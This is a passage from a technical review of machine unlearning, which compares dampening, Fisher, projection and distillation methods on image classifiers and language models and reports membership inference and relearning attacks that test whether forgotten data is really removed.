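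They also tested this explanation directly by freezing the last block and the final layer and training only the earlier layers, which hold a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. The table compares this edit with the saliency mask, in percent.

| Network | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype, CIFAR-10 | Prototype, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
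| Saliency mask | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Earlier layers only | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Retrained | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

A simpler explanation for the equal results is that the loss can evidently produce wrong answers by changing almost any large group of weights, and nothing in it rewards breaking up the cluster of forgotten images. The table also shows that the two tests can disagree. On CIFAR-100, the saliency-masked network matches the retrained one on the prototype test but scores five points higher on the probe. The probe identifies 91.8% of the forgotten images even in networks that never trained on the class, so only the excess over that figure can be left over from training.

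The overlap between masks for different classes suggests that the masks are specific to a class, although Habbati and colleagues cite it as evidence that they barely are. The masks for two different classes share about 57% of their selections, slightly more than the 50% shared by two masks that each select half of the weights at random. If the masks ignored the class, they would be nearly identical. Masks that use the same images with scrambled labels share over 80%, so the selection seems to depend mainly on the images. The scores may therefore find weights that are related to the class, even though training those weights removes no more of the class than training others.

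It is uncertain how far this applies to SSD, because the masks selected weights for fine-tuning rather than dampening. They also covered half of the weights and, unlike SSD's threshold, did not depend on how much a weight matters for the rest of the training data.

In *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a rule closer to SSD's. They reset selected weights to random values, then trained the network on the retain set. When they reset the weights whose Fisher information was much higher on the forget set than on the retain set, the gap between this network and the retrained one grew again as training went on. The same happened when they chose weights at random. The gap stayed small only when they reset the weights whose gradients were most alike on the two sets, which is nearly the opposite of SSD's selection.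 Lee and colleagues argue that, unless reset, these shared weights let training on retained images bring back what the network knew about the forgotten ones. These results cover only class forgetting; in random data forgetting, the gap grew again even with their own selection.

### Relearning what was forgotten

A failed fine-tuning attack is weak evidence that a network has lost its knowledge of a forgotten class. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* reports that the usual relearning attacks, which fine-tune the network on a few forgotten examples, recover little accuracy in image classifiers. The prototype attack succeeds because it directly uses the cluster of features that the class still has, whereas fine-tuning relies on gradient descent to find it. The prototype attack needs only a few images of the class, which an attacker targeting a face recognition system could collect from social networks.

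The survey *SoK* argues that an unlearned network should be judged by the networks near it in weight space as well as by its current outputs. Its recovery attacks search for weights that restore the forgotten class within a limited distance of the current ones. In a test on one class of CIFAR-10, networks unlearned by influence unlearning and gradient ascent responded to the attack very differently from a retrained network, while one unlearned by ordinary fine-tuning responded similarly to it. The test was unusual because the images to forget had been altered in advance to make them hard to learn from, so the original network already did badly on clean images of that class.

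Moving the weights a long way proves little on its own, even if it stops an attacker who can make only small changes from reaching the original network again. Swapping hidden units, for example, moves the weights but changes no outputs. Fisher forgetting can also move the weights far with little effect. If a million weights that the retained data hardly use each receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights move a distance of about 100, and part of that movement may have nothing to do with the forgotten data.

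The kind of certificate available for noisy fine-tuning gives firmer protection, and *SoK* uses it to derive limits on recovery. A recovery attack only processes the weights further, so the guarantee also covers its result. For example, if an attack restores a class in 10% of retrained networks, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ it can restore the class in at most 27% of unlearned ones. SSD, Fisher forgetting and the projection methods have no such limit.

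### Why a deterministic method needs many trained networks

Relearning and prototype tests usually start from one or a few trained networks. Lanyon and colleagues, who found that SSD's results differ widely from one trained network to the next, also show why repeating the edit on a single network doesn't help. Suppose a researcher trains I networks from different random seeds and runs an unlearning method J times on each. The variance of the average result is

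(1/I) × (V_train + V_unlearn/J),

where V_train is the variance between trained networks and V_unlearn is the variance between repeated runs on the same network. Increasing J reduces only the second term. For a deterministic method such as SSD the second term is zero already, so a thousand repetitions on one network would give the same number a thousand times and reveal nothing about the next network.

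The table shows both kinds of variation for subclass forgetting, where Lanyon and colleagues ran each method ten times on every trained network. The figures are typical standard deviations of accuracy on the forgotten subclass, in percentage points, calculated from the average variances. Both versions of SSD use the corrected code.

| Method | Between trained networks | Between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
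| SSD | 17.2 | 0 |
| Loss-free SSD | 6.6 | 0 |
| Incompetent teacher | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Random wrong labels | 2.7 | 6.6 |

SSD's results vary more between trained networks than those of any other method in the table. The loss-free version's results also vary considerably here, although they were very stable in class forgetting.

Measuring SSD's average forget accuracy to within half a point takes thousands of networks. By the same formula, measuring it to within five points takes about 45 networks in subclass forgetting and about 70 in class forgetting. At the average training time that Lanyon and colleagues report, 70 networks take about 26 hours on one GPU. For methods that involve chance, it helps to divide the computing time between training networks and repeating the unlearning on each one. If the two variances are equal and training takes five times as long as unlearning, the best plan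 is about three unlearning runs per trained network.

### Deleting a single record

Averages over a forget set can also hide what happens to each person's data. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* tests single deletions on a task simple enough that the correct result is known exactly. The training set contains each colour-shape pair once, for example 256 pairs from 16 colours and 16 shapes. A small network learns to give every pair the same probability. After a request to delete the red circle, it should never produce that pair and should produce all the others equally often.

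The test draws 1,020 outputs from the edited network and flags a pair as deleted if it appears too rarely among them. It draws 60 outputs when there are 16 pairs and 252 when there are 64. A method covers a pair if the test flags that pair at least 90% of the time when someone requests its deletion, and at most 5% of the time under any other request. The table shows how often the test flagged the requested pair, in percent.

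| Edit | 16 pairs | 64 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SSD | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagonal-Fisher step | 63 | 7 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning, 80 steps | 86 | 39 | 12 |
| Return to the untrained network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Retraining, 800 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Retraining covered every pair at all three sizes. SSD covered none, and its results matched the unedited network's. With 256 pairs, the ceiling on SSD's importance ratio is far above the threshold of 10, so the ceiling can't explain SSD's result at that size.

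The task may explain this result. A network whose weights are all zero gives every pair the same probability, as the original network learned to do, so going back to the untrained network changes nothing in the table. To forget the red circle, the network has to learn an exception, and shrinking weights is a poor way to create one. The reverse is often true of a photograph classifier, which had to build up weights to memorize an image. The result shows that SSD can't meet every deletion request, but it is probably weak evidence of how well SSD removes a memorized photograph.

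The diagonal-Fisher edit takes a single step that raises the loss on the requested record, moving weights with low Fisher information further. It adds no noise, so it is closer to influence unlearning than to Fisher forgetting. With 16 pairs, it often suppressed the requested one, but in the worst case the test also flagged, in 71% of trials, a pair that should have stayed. This is probably because the diagonal ignores interactions between weights. The weights for "red" affect every red shape and those for "circle" affect every coloured circle, so lowering the probability of only the red circle takes a coordinated change. The formula also divides the step by the number of remaining records. That is reasonable when each record has a small influence, but here the deleted pair's probability has to fall to zero however large the data set is.

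Other approximate methods also did poorly. In the main comparison, the best coverage was 98% for 16 pairs but only 17% for 256. In a wider search over training budgets, five of 28 configurations covered all 256 pairs, each after 800 steps, the same number that retraining took.

### Deletions that a test cannot see

In the same experiment, a test that counts colours and shapes separately, instead of counting pairs, detects none of the deletions made by retraining. Removing the red circle lowers the expected number of red outputs in 1,020 draws from about 64 to 60, well within the usual random variation of about eight. Counting pairs makes the deletion easier to detect, because the expected number of red circles falls from four to zero. If the network had kept the red circle, the chance of seeing none would be only about 2%.

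A theorem in the paper sets a limit on any test of this general kind. Suppose the test reduces its observations to d numbers and calculates a weighted sum of them as a score for each of n possible deletions. If another record's deletion may raise a score to at most a fraction ρ of the value that the right deletion gives, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

For 256 records and ρ = 0.1, the test needs at least 73 numbers, and a summary such as average accuracy provides only one. Meeting that minimum doesn't ensure that the test works, because that also depends on which numbers are used.

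Comparisons with unrelated deletions also miss a flaw that can arise when a request covers several records. If it covers two, a score that responds only to the first will pass every such comparison. To catch this, the comparisons must include networks from which only one of the two records has been deleted.

The paper also looks for missed deletions in real photographs, using 502 networks trained on pictures of pets and aircraft. For 7.8% of the photographs, the test detected the deletion only when it used more of the network's features than the final layer does. This is weaker evidence than the colour and shape results. The detailed pet test used one retrained network per photograph and tried ten sets of features, each with a false-alarm rate of up to several percent, so some of the extra detections could be luck.

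### Defeating one attack and failing another

Most unlearning papers use a single membership inference attack. Lee and colleagues ran three on each edited network, based on the loss, the confidence in the correct label, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Two predictions can match on one measure and differ on another. For example, if the correct label has a probability of 0.5, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.5 goes to one wrong class or is split equally between two, but the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.04 in the second.

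The table shows their results, in percent, for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The loss column gives the attack's accuracy in telling forgotten images from test images. The entropy column gives the share of forgotten images judged to be members, and the confidence column gives the share judged to be non-members.

| Network | Loss | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 49.3 | 61.6 | 37.4 |
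| Fine-tuned | 66.0 | 91.5 | 2.1 |
| SSD | 61.3 | 86.2 | 7.7 |
| Incompetent teacher | 59.3 | 64.1 | 18.1 |
| SalUn | 49.0 | 54.2 | 43.1 |

The network that copies an incompetent teacher comes within 2.5 points of the retrained network on entropy but differs from it by 19 points on confidence. SalUn matches the retrained network almost exactly on loss, but not on entropy or confidence. SSD doesn't match it on any of the three. SSD also misclassified 4.1% of the forgotten images and 3.5% of the retained ones, so most of its apparent forgetting was general damage.

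The loss and confidence attacks use the same information, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence. Only the entropy attack targets a different property of the network, although Lee and colleagues describe all three attacks as doing so. The loss attack is trained to separate forgotten images from test images, while the confidence attack is trained to separate retained images from test images.

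This difference in design can matter a great deal. In an experiment with pruned networks, Lee and colleagues used Fisher forgetting to remove one CIFAR-10 class. The loss attack scored 54.3%, close to the 52.7% it scored after retraining, which would normally count as success. But the network still classified 99.7% of the class correctly. The confidence attack classified only 0.9% of the images as non-members, compared with 100% after retraining, and the entropy attack classified 98.0% as members, compared with 32.5%. The noise had evidently done almost nothing to remove the class, and the loss attack alone would not have revealed this.

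They also repeated the test that swaps the labels of some training images between two classes. After unlearning with SSD, the network confused the two classes in 486 test images, compared with 31 after retraining and 297 after fine-tuning. This agrees with Goel and colleagues' earlier finding that SSD did not reduce such confusion.

### Attacks designed for each example

Two years earlier, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, had pointed out a weakness in all attacks of this type: they apply one rule to every image, although some images are easier to classify than others. A network may give a probability of 0.98 to an ordinary cat image it never trained on, while a probability of 0.6 for an oddly lit cat may be a clear sign that it trained on that image.

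Their stronger attack uses a separate rule for each image. The attacker trains many networks, some that learned the image and then unlearned it, and others that were never trained on it. Suppose the first group gives the oddly lit cat an average probability of 0.6 and the second an average of 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network under attack gives 0.58, and the probabilities follow normal distributions, that value is about 50 times as likely for a network that unlearned the image as for one that was never trained on it. A single threshold of 0.9 for all images would miss this evidence, because 0.58 falls below it.

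Hayes and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, such attacks are much more successful than the usual ones, which had made unlearning methods look more private than they were. Several methods protected some forgotten images at the expense of others, partly because networks forget images at different speeds. A stopping point that suits one image is therefore too early or too late for another. A simple attempt to choose stopping points for each image did not solve the problem.

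They also found that unlearning harmed the privacy of people who had not asked for deletion. With two leading methods, SCRUB and a method from Jia and colleagues that prunes the model before unlearning, over half of the retained training images became easier to identify as members of the training set.

Lee and colleagues later applied this attack to four methods. Its accuracy was 81.6% for SalUn, 75.5% for fine-tuning, 75.1% for Kodge and colleagues' projection method, and 59.6% for their own method, compared with 50% for guessing. The simple loss attack had not distinguished SalUn from retraining in the random forgetting experiment. Lee and colleagues did not run the stronger attack on SSD or Fisher forgetting, so their privacy results for those two methods come only from the weaker attacks.

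The per-example attack needs many networks, including some trained without the image in question. This takes too much computation for routine checks, but an attacker with similar data and enough computing power could still carry it out.

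## Use on large language models

The strongest attacks on image classifiers need many retrained networks for comparison, but retraining even one large language model is usually too expensive. Such a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text, its pretraining corpus, and checking one deletion would mean repeating that training. Researchers have still applied dampening, curvature, projection and noise methods to language models. The measured results below come from models with 100 million to 7 billion weights.

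### Facts and skills instead of a list of examples

For a large language model, the retain set is almost the whole training corpus, so methods use a sample in its place. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) removes passages of the Pile, the corpus its models were trained on, and uses a set of Wikipedia articles to protect everything else. *FIRM* (2026), which combines unlearning edits from several participants, estimates each participant's diagonal Fisher from only 20 sequences of at most 512 tokens. A sample of at most about 10,000 tokens contains few rare facts, so a weight that stores a rare fact missing from the sample will look unimportant.

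*FIRM* also averages the loss over a sequence before squaring the gradient, so gradients of opposite sign from different tokens can cancel. The batching shortcut has the same effect with images.

The target of unlearning has also changed, since a developer may want a model to lose a skill, or a fact that appears in thousands of documents. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, define unlearning as removing ability on a dataset that exemplifies a skill or behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, point out that the forget and retain sets are then curated examples that need not come from the training data. Retraining a model on everything except code would require deciding what counts as code in every document, so most studies measure how much of the skill is lost and how much of the model's other ability remains.

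The TOFU benchmark makes retraining possible by using invented facts, which a model learns only during fine-tuning. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. To retrain, they repeat only the fine-tuning without those authors, which took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes for a model with a billion weights. They found that the starting model matters here too. Across five training seeds, the scores for gradient ascent covered nearly the whole possible range. TOFU tests only the removal of facts learned in brief fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may be harder to remove.

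### Pruning neurons and choosing where to train

SSD needs little adaptation for language models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, applies SSD with the average negative log-probability of the next tokens as the loss. It searches thresholds from 0.1 to 5, whereas Foster and colleagues used 10 for their ResNet-18. At a threshold of 0.1, SSD can select a weight that matters nearly ten times as much to the retained text as to the text to be forgotten.

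Pochinkov and Schoots remove whole neurons instead, without calculating any gradients:

1. Run the model on samples of both kinds of text and record each neuron's average absolute activation.
2. Divide the average on the forget text by the average on the retained text.
3. Set the input and output weights to zero for the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios.
4. Recalculate the averages and repeat.

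A neuron whose activation averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text has a ratio of 3. The ratio doesn't measure what the rest of the network does with the activation, so a neuron with a high ratio can still hardly affect the output.

In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Code and general text were harder to separate in smaller models, and separating Python from other code was harder than separating code from general text.

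In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately, was much more selective than pruning attention neurons. The largest gap between the two accuracy losses was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6 points. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes neurons more specialised. OPT used dropout and Pythia didn't, but the two models also have different activation functions, so dropout may not be the cause.

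They also removed about 0.5% of each kind of neuron from Llama-2-7B to make it less toxic. The share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero, but such a test uses 1,000 comments, so 1.5% is only 15. The score on a general knowledge test fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. They did not test whether further training brings a pruned skill back, because of the cost.

Cha and colleagues use an importance ratio to choose where training starts. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For each weight, they divide the empirical Fisher on the forget text by that on the retained text, then sum these ratios along each row of W. They multiply each row by the square root of its sum, keep the r strongest directions of the result, and undo the scaling. This gives starting values for B and A whose product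 reproduces the rows that matter most to the forget text. They subtract this product from W so that the model's outputs don't change at first, then train only A and B.

Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the rows' totals are 9 and 1. The scaled rows have lengths 3 and 1, so with r = 1 the correction contains exactly the first row, and the second stays in the frozen matrix. Because every weight in a row counts equally, this selection is much coarser than SSD's.

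They also replace gradient ascent, whose loss can grow without limit, with a loss of 1 + p − q, which stays between 0 and 2. Here p is the probability of the token to forget and q is the probability of the most probable other token. The table shows results for forgetting 32 passages of 200 tokens with GPT-Neo 2.7B, averaged over five forget sets. All the edits also included training on retained text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

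| Weights trained | Loss on forget text | Fisher start | Epochs | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | – | 52.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrections only | Gradient ascent | No | 14.0 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Corrections only | Gradient ascent | Yes | 6.8 | 44.8 | 68.7 |
| Corrections only | Bounded | No | 17.8 | 49.6 | 22.2 |
| Corrections only | Bounded | Yes | 10.3 | 49.6 | 16.0 |
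| All | Bounded | No | 6.6 | 51.8 | 10.7 |

The Fisher-based starting values sped up forgetting with both losses, but with gradient ascent they also increased the damage. Training all the weights with the bounded loss worked best and used no Fisher information, but it needs more memory. The Fisher-based values were compared with random ones, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the Fisher ratios and how much from starting with existing weights.

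On the TOFU benchmark with Llama-2-7B, the Fisher-based initialization sometimes made the model forget too much. During training, its answers came to resemble those of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, then diverged again. Cha and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect. A developer without a retrained model for comparison would not know when to stop training.

### Removing the flattest directions

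In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) try to remove memorized text without a list of what to remove. They delete the parts of the weights with the lowest Fisher information on general text.

The loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to certain weights, but these weights differ from passage to passage, so the curvature averaged over many texts can be low. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and zero for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second has a curvature of 0.1.

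The edit uses the Kronecker-factored approximation, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. From about 20 million tokens, Merullo and colleagues calculate one matrix for a layer's inputs and one for its output gradients. Let vⱼ and uᵢ be the eigenvectors of these matrices, and μⱼ and λᵢ their eigenvalues. The layer's weights are then a sum of components

(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ,

each with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public, they edited two weight matrices in each of three late layers.

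The table shows how often the model continued a memorized text exactly. For passages from the training data, it had to produce the next 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. For historical quotations, it had to produce the last eight tokens.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages (%) | Quotations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
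| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off from a list of memorized passages, so it did much worse on quotations that were not on the list. The calculation for the curvature edit needs no such list, but the researchers used 500 memorized passages to choose the layers and the strength of the edit. Plain SVD removes the weakest directions of the weight matrices without using data or curvature, and it did about as well as the curvature edit on this model. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-weight model, which completed 27.7% of the quotations after that edit and 39.6% after plain SVD.

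The edit also removed much that nobody had asked the 7-billion-weight model to forget.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. Fisher noise likewise reduces accuracy most on rare images.

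Some of the memorized text also remained. When the researchers varied the prompts' position in the text, the average exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to remove memories fully and expect further tuning to bring some back. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which studies edits of this type, concludes that such edits do not support the fine-grained deletion that unlearning requires.

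*CurvDelta* (2026) uses the same approximation to protect knowledge. It calculates the curvature on text to preserve, then restricts weight updates to low-curvature directions. On TOFU and MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, the edited models retained other knowledge nearly as well as the retrained reference did. But rare facts and arithmetic also rely on low-curvature directions, so the method probably protects them only if the preserved text represents them well.

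### Projecting away from retained text

Null-space projection carries over from image networks with little change. *KUDA* (2026) treats directions with singular values below a threshold as unused by the retained text and projects the forgetting gradients onto them. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts LoRA corrections in a similar way and also trains the model to give a specified safe response to each question it should no longer answer.

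Other methods leave the original weights untouched. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* inserts an extra matrix after selected blocks of the network. The matrix starts as the identity, and unlearning changes only this matrix, so removing it restores the original model. *Nullify* (2026) corrects the activations while the model runs. Both can suit an online service whose users never see the weights, but anyone who can download the model can run it without the added matrix or correction.

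*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) projects the model's hidden states to handle repeated unlearning requests. Once a projection has removed a component from a hidden state, later projections cannot recover it, so a new request does not undo an earlier one. Fine-tuning might bypass the projection by encoding the same information in the remaining directions.

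### What brief fine-tuning brings back

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models lose what they appear to forget. They applied six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and training on random labels, to Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then briefly fine-tuned the models. None of the six methods uses Fisher information to edit the weights. The table shows percent accuracy for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, followed by fine-tuning on the forget set.

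| Requests and learning rate | Text | Original | Unlearned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Forget | 78.9 | 60.3 | 76.9 |
| | Retain | 65.5 | 50.9 | 65.5 |
| 100 requests, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Forget | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| | Retain | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 100 requests, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forget | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| | Retain | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

At the lower learning rate, 100 unlearning requests seemed to destroy the model, but brief fine-tuning restored it. At the higher rate, the model permanently lost the forget set, but it lost everything else too. Xu and colleagues use "irreversible forgetting" only for a lasting loss confined to the forget set, and no method achieved this in any setting they tabulate.

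They use the diagonal empirical Fisher as one of four diagnostics. Unlearning shifted the distribution of its values downwards, so the loss had become less sensitive to the weights. When forgetting was reversible, fine-tuning moved the distribution back, and fine-tuning on retained or unrelated text worked almost as well as using the forget set. This suggests that much of the model's internal structure had survived. However, the distribution is a coarse measure, because it would stay the same if two weights swapped Fisher values of 9 and 1.

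The recovered accuracy is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning on the forget set would teach any model something about it. This may be why accuracy sometimes exceeded the original model's, though Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to a beneficial side effect of unlearning. Separating recovery from new learning requires a comparison with a model that never saw the data.

Lee and colleagues made that comparison on much smaller models, with 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until their predictions were nearly identical. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies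 differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual model's weights must still have held knowledge of Korean. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

*The WMDP Benchmark* likewise reports that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored what its own unlearning method had suppressed.

### Adding noise and repairing the damage

*Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) applies Fisher forgetting to language models almost unchanged, adding Gaussian noise scaled by the inverse fourth root of an approximate Hessian. The noise scale is even harder to transfer from an image network to a language model than from one image network to another, because the predicted rise in loss grows with the number of weights. With covariance λF⁻¹, the λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Golatkar and colleagues used on small networks would raise the loss of a model with 7 billion weights by a predicted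 1,750. Keeping the predicted rise to 0.1 would require a λ of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

Lee and colleagues instead accept the damage and repair it. Their method, UNDO, first suppresses the unwanted skill by ordinary unlearning, which gives weights w. It then damages a copy of the model,

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN,

where N is a set of fresh random starting weights. Finally, it trains the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. Those outputs show little of the unwanted skill, so the repair mostly restores the others. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise 6% as large as a fresh starting weight. Unlike Fisher noise, the damage does not depend on which weights the retained text needs.

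On the 100-million-weight models, a larger α made relearning slower and the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires labels for all of it. The noise mattered less than the shrinking, since changing β made little difference for most values of α.

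The test on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. UNDO slowed the relearning of biological and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original corpus. UNDO therefore matched retraining only on the 100-million-weight models.
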